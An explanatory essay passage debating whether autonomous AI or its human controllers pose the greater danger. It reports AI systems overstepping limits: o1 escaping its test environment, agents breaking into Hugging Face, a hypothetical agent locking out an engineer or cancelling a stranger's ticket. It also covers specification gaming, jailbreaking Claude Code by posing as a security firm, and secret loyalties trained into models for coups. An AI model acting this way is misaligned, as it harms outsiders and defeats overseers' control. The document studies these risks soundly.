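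A time horizon measures what an agent can do when people let it act, but doesn't show how often they do. Few companies would let a system that failed half the time run their payroll. But longer horizons make human approval more burdensome. When a model could handle only three-minute jobs, its user lost little time by reading each suggestion and carrying it out. A job that would take a person two working days may involve hundreds of steps, as in the 600-step example, so better agents have strengthened Gwern's economic argument.

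### Why possible separation may not last

*Aren't AIs just tools?* disputes that developers can separate generality from agency, because training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is good evidence that an agent may take steps its makers did not expect. But o1 had a task to finish and access to a computer, so the example is weaker evidence about a system with neither.

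But users could turn even a Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could ask it what to do next to reach a goal, carry out the answer, tell the system what happened and ask again. A short program could run this loop without a person. A developer can therefore build a broad system without goals but be unable to guarantee that users won't turn it into an agent.

Karnofsky anticipated that some people would launch agents to gain power over their rivals. He argued that anyone so reckless would ignore theories of safe agent design too, so the right response was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of disaster might slow the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to remain. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can end the race, and hope a safe alternative would make an agreement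 easier, since countries would have less to give up.

In January 2026, Bengio said he was convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). He acknowledged that most leading companies were still pursuing agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that he now wants companies, governments and the laboratories' employees to stop developing ever more capable AI. Even if LawZero's design works, it won't protect anyone from agents that other developers release without a guardrail.

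## The view that people directing AI are the greater danger

LawZero's predictor would have no goals of its own, but its owner still would. Some people therefore think disobedient machines are a smaller danger than machines that do exactly what a malicious, careless or unaccountable person wants. Past cases clearly show that human direction doesn't make even narrow software safe. They are weaker evidence that people are the *greater* danger, because in most of them somebody could eventually notice the harm and stop it.

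### Who controls AI, and for what

The economist Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate, makes this case in the Oman Observer's *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024). He argues that the effects of any technology depend on who controls it, what they want and which rules bind them. His example is a driver who used a car as a weapon at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. Safety research would not have prevented the attack, because the car did what its driver wanted.

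Acemoglu's main argument is that whoever controls AI could do serious harm with it before AI can act autonomously. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040 and no AI system acts autonomously before then. By 2039, some company or government, which Acemoglu calls Corporation X, would control extremely capable AI. If Corporation X wanted to destroy democracy, it could use its AI to do so a year before any machine was able to rebel. It could also damage democracy unintentionally, for instance by enriching its shareholders until inequality became too great for democracy to work.

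Safeguards against malicious users wouldn't restrain Corporation X, because the company could use its own technology however it liked. Acemoglu doesn't expect a rival company to keep it in check either, since competition might make both more ruthless. He concludes that even if researchers worked out how to align AGI with human objectives, people would be safe only if institutions were strong enough to restrain technology companies and hold governments to account.

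The argument shows that people could do terrible things with AI before AGI exists, but not that AGI would be less dangerous than those people. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* raises a similar objection to an earlier article, in which Acemoglu listed harms from narrow AI and then advised readers to stop worrying about superintelligence. The reply compares his reasoning to arguing that climate change can't cause famine in 2100 because it is already causing hurricanes.

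Acemoglu's timeline also depends on AI not becoming autonomous before AGI. He says that if it did, the earlier date would be the one that counts. By that rule, the date may already have passed, because the agents of 2026 work for long periods without approval and some have exceeded their instructions. Companies still decide whether to run these agents, so it still matters who owns them, but the owners are no longer fully in control.

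Acemoglu aims his remedies at the owners. In *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, he calls for antitrust action against the dominant platforms, regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons, rights for people over the data that AI uses, and public investment in AI that complements human workers. Breaking up a company might leave Corporation X with less power to abuse, but none of these measures would make a superintelligence easier to switch off. By August 2026, he was also criticising the tone of the whole debate, telling Fortune (2026) that people escalate arguments about AI, as they do in politics, because it gets attention.

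The political scientist Joseph Nye also thought that narrow AI deserved more attention, whatever might happen with AGI. Project Syndicate reports that he pointed to autonomous weapons and new forms of biological warfare, neither of which requires a machine with broad abilities or goals of its own. Most Americans also seem to worry more about human misuse of AI than about autonomous agents, according to a Quinnipiac University poll.

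### Why obedience can make a seizure of power easier

Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed many people's help. A general planning a coup must persuade officers and soldiers to join him, and he then needs police, clerks and tax collectors to run the country. Any of them may refuse, warn somebody or deliberately work slowly. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this check by replacing the people whose cooperation a usurper needs.

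They describe several routes to such a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him, and the hidden loyalty might survive testing and spread to every army or ministry that bought the model. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

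A coup is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 1,000, and each has a 1% chance of warning the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody gives a warning is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and the plotters need only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%.

Human soldiers watch one another when deciding whether to support a coup, and it can succeed because everyone expects it to. Copies of the same AI model would act even less independently. If its developers had reliably trained the model to refuse to help with coups, nearly every copy would refuse, which would be a stronger check than a few reluctant officers. But if someone had trained a secret loyalty into the model, nearly all the copies would have it.

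This argument exposes an ambiguity in the definition of human-directed AI, which doesn't specify which people must be able to correct or stop the AI. An AI army that only a dictator could correct or stop might fully satisfy the definition. Better methods of making AI obedient would then strengthen the dictator.

Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to assist in coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and give several groups access to the most powerful capabilities. Training an AI to refuse some of its owner's orders, which may worry people who fear disobedient machines, doesn't require training it to resist correction. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd can still hand over his rifle when told to. The harder problem is that an owner who is free to retrain the AI can remove the refusal, so somebody must also control who may change the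 model.

No one has yet carried out such a coup, and the argument is a forecast about systems able to replace soldiers and officials. The argument also depends more on AI being general-purpose than Acemoglu's slogan about control suggests. A program that only recognises faces can help a secret police force, but it can't replace the officers who make arrests, the clerks who keep records and the advisers who plan. Anyone convinced by the argument therefore has a reason to fear general-purpose AI in particular, even if people always set its goals.

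### A drug-discovery program and a list of poisons

People can also misuse narrow AI that has almost no autonomy. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Ekins and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Swiss government laboratory asked a small American company to speak about possible misuse of its program, which proposed molecules that might make good drugs. The company's scientists had spent decades using computers to improve health, and they write that misuse had never occurred to them.

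The program normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic, but for the talk, the researchers made it favour them. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. The molecules included known chemical weapons and new compounds that the program predicted would be even more poisonous. In *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Fabio Urbina told Scientific American that the process "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

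The program followed its instructions exactly. It would have searched for a cancer drug if people had asked for one, so the danger came entirely from their request. The experiment is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that human-set goals are safe.

The experiment showed how easily people could redirect the program, but not how close anyone came to making a weapon. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug-design methods, points out that nobody made or tested the proposed molecules. The experiment therefore didn't show that the program's predictions were correct. An attacker would still have to find a way to make the substance, obtain the ingredients, survive the chemistry, produce enough of it and get it to the victims. The program did none of this. Chemical weapons already existed, so a lack of ideas was probably never the main thing stopping attackers.

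Some of the remaining obstacles may shrink. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by advisers to the body that oversees the international ban on chemical weapons, warns that people could combine AI tools that plan how to make a chemical with laboratories that customers operate remotely. A customer might never handle the ingredients or equipment, so inspectors who monitored purchases would see only part of the activity. Automated laboratories are still mostly found in advanced research, but companies are making them cheaper to run and easier to buy.

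The advisers suggest that companies check who their customers are, screen requests for dangerous chemicals and test AI models for dangerous abilities before release. They also want the OPCW to use the same kind of AI to identify chemicals of concern before an attacker does. A narrow program can help whichever side controls it, but defenders have to prepare for many possible poisons because an attacker needs only one that works.

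### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, began losing about $10 million a minute, though nobody at the company meant any harm. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the findings of the US financial regulator, the SEC, traces the accident to a program that routed orders to stock exchanges. The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop sending them once it had bought or sold enough shares.

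Knight had installed new code on the program's servers in the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function the company had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally counted shares to determine when to stop. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never checked whether the old function still worked. The new code reused the switch that had turned the old function on. When customers' orders arrived with the switch set to "yes", seven servers ran the new code, and the eighth ran the old function and kept trading.

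To fill just 212 customer orders, the program sent millions of orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on the shares it hadn't meant to trade. The trades also affected other investors by moving the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%.

People had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but the company hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. Managers saw on a screen that an unusually large holding of shares was building up, but the monitoring system had no way to stop the orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too. They had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the program from the market.

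The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million and blamed the company's lack of safeguards. A second technician checking the installation, or an automatic limit on how much the program traded, could have prevented the loss.

The program was hardly AI in the modern sense, since people had written its rules and it learned nothing. It was narrow, had no goals of its own and didn't resist being stopped. Yet its makers couldn't control it in time, so setting a machine's goal isn't enough to control it.

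But the accident needed both human carelessness and a machine that acted without approval, so it supports worries about autonomy as much as worries about the people in charge. If an employee had had to approve each order, the same fault might have led to only a few bad trades. The accident is stronger evidence that a machine doesn't have to be general to be dangerous.

### Robodebt and who had the power to stop it

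Knight's managers wanted the trading to stop as soon as they understood what was happening. Institutions can do more lasting harm when the people who control a system defend it. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people it thought had received too much welfare. The computer took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

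This method fails whenever income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as having secretly earned A$500 in every fortnight she was out of work. She would then have to prove that she didn't owe the government money, perhaps by finding payslips several years old.

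When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement with victims of the Robodebt scheme in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The royal commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

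Robodebt was barely AI. It relied on simple arithmetic, dividing a number by 26, and didn't learn from data. Automation mattered because it let the government pursue far more people without staff checking each case. The government's own lawyers had questioned the method's legality before the scheme began, but officials chose it anyway, and ministers defended it for years.

In a Dutch scandal that involved something closer to AI, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and used a self-learning model to select applications for closer checks. One of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of personal data. But officials applied the rules that made parents repay large sums over small mistakes. A fairer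 model would have changed who came under suspicion but would not have made the punishment less harsh.

Robodebt lasted about four years, although any minister could have ended it in an afternoon. Knight's staff, by contrast, took 45 minutes to stop a program they didn't understand. Being able to shut a system down is of little use when the people with that power don't want to use it. Robodebt's victims had to rely on lawyers, journalists and courts to make the government stop, which supports Acemoglu's emphasis on institutions. People in a country with weaker courts might have more to fear from the same system.

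### What general-purpose systems add to misuse

A drug-discovery program can't write a fraudulent email, but a language model can help with many kinds of crime, and an agent can carry some of them out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025, that used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

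The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. It got around Claude's safety training by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences. eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* explains that the operators set high-level goals, and the AI broke these into smaller tasks, such as scanning networks for weaknesses and testing stolen passwords.

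Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each attack. The human operators chose the targets, built the software that ran the agents, and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude's output also sometimes included made-up passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators couldn't rely on it without checking.

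These figures come from the company that made the model, and outsiders can't easily check them. The 80–90% also measures how much work people avoided, so it gives little weight to decisions like choosing a target, which may take one minute of a month-long operation. Still, if labour were the only limit, a team that did 10–20% of the work itself could run five to ten times as many attacks.

In this case, people set the final goal and the agent set many intermediate ones. The attack supports the worry about human misuse, because it would not have happened without the spies. It also supports the worry about autonomy, because the spies would have needed many more skilled hackers if their agent had had to ask permission at every step. This reduced need for hackers also fits the worry about coups, because each hacker the group no longer needed was one fewer person who could refuse to take part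 or reveal the operation.

Evidence from biology is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Some could use large language models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

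The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial doesn't show that AI made anyone perform worse, and it doesn't rule out some benefit. Participants with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that they were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task as those without. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, from a modest disadvantage to a large advantage.

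This study is much better evidence about misuse than a model's score on a biology exam, because people had to do the work. It counts against the claim that in mid-2025 a chatbot could turn almost anyone into a capable virologist. But newer models may give better help than the ones tested. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might gain more from advice because she can already handle the equipment.

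The difference between the spying campaign and the trial may have more to do with what the models could do than with how much they knew. Hacking takes place on computers, so an agent can carry out most of an attack itself. Laboratory work still needs a person to do it by hand, and a novice can spill a sample while following perfect instructions. Remote laboratories could narrow this gap, which is one reason the OPCW's advisers want to monitor them.

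### Whether people can undo the harm

People who fear autonomous AI can accept all these cases and still think a machine beyond human control would be worse. When people cause harm with AI, others can usually still notice and respond. Knight disconnected its program, Australian courts stopped unlawful debt collection, and Anthropic closed the spies' accounts. Nobody could stop a superintelligence that successfully resisted correction.

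This reply is strongest for financial harm and ordinary mistakes. A government can return a wrongly collected debt with interest. Repayment may not undo all the harm, as it didn't for families who told the Robodebt inquiry that a relative had taken their own life after being pursued for money. But the scheme didn't prevent Australians from finding out what had happened or changing the law.

Weapons are a harder case for the reply. Arresting a terrorist doesn't bring back his victims or stop a virus he has already released. The virus copies itself, so it would keep spreading without any AI. People could still limit the damage with quarantines, treatments and vaccines, but how much would depend on how fast the disease spread and how many people it killed before they acted. With the worst biological weapons, the outcome might be much the same whether a person or a machine decided to use them.

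Entrenched power also threatens the reply because it can remove the people who would do the correcting. Surveillance may already help governments do this. In research described in Project Syndicate, Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were particularly likely to buy Chinese surveillance technology, such as facial-recognition AI, in years of domestic unrest. Countries that imported a lot of it also seemed less likely to become mature democracies than similar countries that imported little.

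These are associations, and a government already planning to crush its opponents may be more likely to buy cameras. Still, the findings fit the idea that narrow AI under firm human control can make political change harder. Facial recognition still leaves a ruler dependent on police officers, who can refuse to act on a match. AI that replaced the officers would remove that dependence, which is what Davidson and his co-authors fear.

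Dictators have usually had weaknesses that their subjects could wait for or exploit. They grow old, quarrel with their generals and run out of money to pay their troops. An AI police force wouldn't need wages or side with protesters, and a dying ruler could pass control of it to his heir. For everyone outside the regime, this would be much like losing control to a machine, because they couldn't correct or stop the system in either case.

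A human tyranny would probably still be better than human extinction. A ruler needs air, food and a habitable planet, usually wants living subjects, and might change his mind. A machine with an unwanted final goal might have no use for any of these things. People who fear autonomous AI can therefore argue that an AI takeover would be the worse outcome. But an AI-enabled dictatorship could still be the greater risk if it is much more likely, and nobody has good enough evidence to compare the two probabilities.

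One disaster could also lead to the other. Someone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with weapons, communications and government offices, while excluding most of the people who could have checked its behaviour. If the AI had goals that the usurper hadn't detected, it would then have the means to pursue them. Keeping many people involved in running an army would make it harder for either a usurper or a faulty AI to take control. But it would also make the army slower and more expensive than a rival's automated one, so generals would face the same pressure to remove people that companies face when they turn a chatbot into an agent.

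## The view that the fear projects human motives onto machines

People who fear AI's owners more than AI itself must assume that the machines will stay obedient. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun support this assumption by arguing that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine will have it only if someone builds it in. They are probably right that intelligence alone doesn't produce this wish. But the main arguments that AI is dangerous don't depend on such a wish, because a machine can do harm in pursuit of a goal without wanting power or feeling any desire.

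### Why a clever machine need not be ambitious

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) argues that people who imagine a robot takeover are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Intelligence, in his view, is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. He attributes the existence of tyrants and serial killers to the way natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate. He finds it telling that so few people who predict disaster imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve any problem but with no desire to kill innocent people or rule the world.

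LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue much the same in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males, who are presumably no more intelligent, often fight for dominance.

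These animals show that intelligence and ambition don't always occur together, but we can't tell from a couple of species how often that will be true of machines. Zador and LeCun were writing in 2019, before most people had used a language model. They reasoned that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. Language models didn't either, but they learned from text written by people who did, and Bengio worries that they pick up human motives from it. Evolution may therefore influence machines indirectly. If an agent acts to keep itself running, it makes little practical difference whether it has a survival instinct or only imitates one.

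Pinker's premise is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which also separates goals from intelligence. Bostrom has also warned against projecting human motives onto machines, and *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* quotes his explanation that an artificial mind need not share the motives of a social species, such as group loyalty or concern for its reputation. Pinker's conclusion that a machine need not want to rule people follows from the premise, and so does Bostrom's conclusion that it need not care about them.

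### LeCun's position since 2025

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs.

The Decoder reports that in a debate in late 2025, he said danger would arise only if systems became autonomous, and that language models posed no existential threat because they couldn't truly plan. He proposed giving more intelligent systems hard-coded goals and guardrails, which he compared to people's evolved social inhibitions.

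In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. But he expects them to work like diligent research assistants, and says "we will still be their boss". He is predicting that people will choose to stay in charge, which assumes that they will be able to.

LeCun does see a danger in current agents, but he worries about their incompetence rather than ambition. In April 2026, he said that almost none of them could predict the results of their actions, which "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026).

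LeCun explained the accidents of that summer in the same way. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes (closed test environments) meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed.

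People who fear autonomous AI could accept most of this explanation. Omohundro's chess robot also does what its makers asked, and it resists being switched off as a side effect. Agents that attack an outside company while carrying out a task are a real example of harm without malice. The two sides disagree about whether engineers can keep building sandboxes that contain agents as the agents get better at finding ways out.

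In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI would improve gradually, field by field, so no superhuman machine would suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that, with proper standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. But jets became safe partly because investigators learned from decades of crashes, none of which threatened everyone. The comparison is reassuring only if AI's early failures are also small enough to learn from.

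### Goals without desires

In an essay for Asia Times, the journalist Jan Krikke traces the fear of AGI to the assumptions that intelligence brings the ability to form goals, that forming goals takes agency, that agency implies a will, and that a will may seek to dominate. He thinks these assumptions come from Western philosophy since Descartes, which treats intelligence as an inner property of an individual mind. Classical Chinese philosophy, by contrast, treats *zhi* (wisdom or knowledge) as dependent on context and relationships. Krikke thinks this helps explain why people in Asia usually see AI as a tool.

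The evidence for a cultural difference is mixed. Only the American participants in the ShopWise experiment took autonomy as a sign of misaligned interests, but many Japanese respondents feared humanlike robots.

Krikke's better argument is that a model can optimise for an objective without desiring anything. He says a model that deceives a tester has found a strategy that scores well on the objective its engineers designed, much as AlphaGo found moves that astonished Go experts. He calls such behaviour disturbing and wants people to investigate it, but he thinks it is a mistake to go from "the model found a clever way to maximize reward" to "the model wants power".

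In Krikke's chain, goals and the ability to act on them are enough to create the danger, even without the last step, a will. Suppose a company rewards an agent for keeping its servers running. An engineer keeps restarting them to install updates, so the agent revokes her password. It can do this without resenting her, enjoying its authority or being aware of its own existence. To predict the lockout, she would have needed to know what result the agent's behaviour steered toward and what it had permission to do.

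The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. A pilot chased by a heat-seeking missile can usefully assume that it "wants" to reach his engine, without wondering about its feelings. Bostrom uses the idea of goals in a similar way. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes passages in which he leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and makes no assumption about whether it would have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something.

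Pinker asks why an AI would ever want to disable its safeguards. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complain that he overlooks instrumental convergence, which gives a system a reason to get around any safeguard that stops it from finishing its task. This does not establish how often real systems would act on that reason.

People can still read too much into talk of goals. The pilot would be wrong to expect the missile to feel disappointed when it missed. Likewise, a chatbot that writes about longing for freedom may only be continuing a familiar kind of story. A system would give better evidence of a goal if it kept working toward the same result after someone blocked its first route, especially if it had no sign that anyone was watching.

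### Whether a superintelligence would keep a foolish goal

Müller and Cannon raise a different objection. They doubt that a machine could be intelligent enough to escape human control and still never question a goal like making paperclips. They reduce the case for existential risk to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
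2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given goal. Because the word changes meaning between the premises, they don't together support the conclusion.

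Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful, because a general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as humans do. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that it was a waste of a life, and a superintelligence should be at least as able to realize this.

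If "intelligence" means only instrumental skill, the first premise becomes doubtful. AlphaGo is superhuman at choosing moves and threatens nobody, because it evaluates only positions on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, as Omohundro's robot does about its power supply. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to reason beyond the given task as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may choose to lose a battle to win the war.

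Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved AlphaGo. Believers in the risk suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. A machine that could think far enough beyond the game to consider being turned off could presumably also ask whether winning at Go matters.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the machine could consider the second thought and reject it. To decide whether one goal is better than another, it needs a standard, and its only standard is the goal it already has. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) gives the example of a paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would compare the two choices by how many paperclips each led to, and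 would almost always keep its goal.

He allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might promise the maximiser a mountain of paperclips if it switched to protecting ecosystems, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it found if it didn't. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Knowing about ethics wouldn't necessarily help either. If someone pointed out that killing everybody would break the Ten Commandments, the machine could agree and carry on, because it doesn't care about the commandments. Häggström compares its dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose. The addict may still reason very well about how to get the money.

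Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if three disputed claims about ethics were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubts that all three are true, and adds that people might not be safe even if they were. If the moral truth were that only pleasure matters, a machine that acted on it might replace humans with something that feels pleasure more efficiently.

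Häggström's reply defends the original argument well, because it shows how a machine's skill at achieving its goals could be broad enough to threaten people without ever giving it better goals. But the reply assumes a machine with one fixed final goal by which it judges everything else, and he admits that this makes his reasoning slightly circular. People don't seem to have such a goal, and language models may not either, since they learn many conflicting tendencies from human writing. In a system like that, one tendency might correct another, as a person's kindness sometimes restrains his greed, but nothing guarantees that the better tendency would win.

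The ability to revise goals could therefore make a machine either safer or more dangerous. A system that could see that making paperclips is pointless might stop, but one that people had carefully trained to look after hospital patients could also reconsider its goal and conclude that the hospital's money would do more good elsewhere. Müller and Cannon think some ethical arguments for human extinction might persuade a superintelligent being, although they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. Their objection to the risk argument also relies on a machine that can choose its own final goals, which is what many people fear about general AI.

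They still say that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly, and that existential risk deserves investigation because their own argument could be wrong.

### Whether people will build in the safeguards

Pinker expects engineers to make AI safe with the common sense that went into food processors, cars and table saws. Table saws are an awkward example because they injure tens of thousands of Americans a year. Most still lack a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin, although saws with one have been on sale for about two decades.

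In 2015, Pinker also thought progress was so slow that people would have plenty of time to test each improvement. Progress has since been faster than he expected, as the growth in METR's time horizons shows. This weakens his case for trusting safeguards, which relied on slow progress, but it doesn't affect his point about the origins of ambition.

According to ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he has also argued that a system pursuing one goal and ignoring all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically advanced society would put it in charge of anything. Yet people can give a foolish machine power because they fail to notice that it is foolish, as Knight Capital did when it gave a program like that access to the stock market.

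The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain more fully how people might stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, they distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. Organisations usually adopt new technology slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if laboratories make rapid progress. Meanwhile, people can control AI without relying on it to have good motives, using methods familiar from other industries, such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdown.

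Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would put a paperclip maximiser in charge of a factory. A system would first have to perform well on less important jobs, where a habit of taking instructions too literally would soon become obvious. Like Acemoglu, they think the outcome depends heavily on institutions, but they are more optimistic that ordinary institutions can cope.

However, slow adoption gives little protection inside an AI laboratory. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so caution at hospitals or banks could not have stopped them. Competition can also make companies less cautious, as when they stop asking people to approve an agent's steps. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. In it, they agreed that very capable AGI would not be a normal technology if people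 developed and deployed it soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance therefore depends partly on their forecast of slower change.

Krikke also fears that stories about uncontrollable machines will help a few large companies and powerful states claim that only they can be trusted with AI. He calls for independent audits, public reporting of very large training runs and legal liability for developers. Aguirre, who fears the machines themselves, proposes some of the same measures. A government could adopt such rules without first deciding whether a machine can want anything.

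### Films and everyday talk

Krikke blames two films in particular for Western fears. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence system called Skynet becomes conscious, decides that humans are a threat and tries to exterminate them. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer can't tell a simulated nuclear war from a real one and nearly starts a real one. The criticism that people project human motives onto machines fits Skynet, which acts out of fear, but not the *WarGames* computer, which has no ambition and only tries to win the game it was built to play.

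Everyday language tends to suggest that machines have human motives. When a headline calls an agent "rogue" or says it "escaped", readers may wonder whether it hates its makers. It would be more useful to ask what task it had, what it could access and who could have stopped it. LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes at least draws attention to those questions.

Pinker and LeCun give good reason to doubt that greater intelligence alone would make a machine vengeful or power-loving. But intelligence doesn't produce obedience or kindness either. If a desire to dominate has to come from a machine's design or training, so does caring about people and accepting correction. LeCun proposes guardrails to build in those qualities, but he hasn't yet shown that they would work in a machine as intelligent as the ones he expects.

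## Whether goals set by humans keep a system under human control

Choosing a machine's goal doesn't by itself keep the machine under control. In 2026, AI agents working on tasks people had given them broke into another company's computers and tried to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that human-set goals make AI safe. They are much weaker evidence that machines adopt final goals of their own, because the agents mostly seem to have been trying to complete their tasks.

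### How a system can miss the purpose

A company might want an AI agent to get its staff to meetings on time and at a reasonable price. If the company scores the agent only on ticket prices, the agent may book a cheap flight that lands after the meeting has ended. The company has stated its objective badly, and the agent's behavior is called specification gaming.

Now suppose the company scores the agent on both punctuality and price, but taking the train was the best option for every trip in its training. The agent may have learned to book trains rather than to get people to meetings, and nobody would notice until someone had a meeting somewhere trains don't go, such as an island.

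An agent that had learned the right goal could still do harm while pursuing it. If the only suitable flight was full, the agent might free a seat by cancelling a stranger's ticket. The company never mentioned other passengers, so this could also be called a badly stated objective, but no one can list every harmful step in advance. Employers normally expect their staff to respect unwritten limits.

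The company could correct the late flights with a better score and the preference for trains with more varied training. Neither change would protect the stranger's ticket, so the company would also have to make the agent ask before cancelling anything, deny it access to other people's bookings, or train it to give weight to how it gets results.

### A boat and a coin

Researchers saw the first two of these faults in narrow systems years before anyone sold AI agents. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. The aim of the game is to finish the race, but players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI rewarded the agent for points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than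 human players on average.

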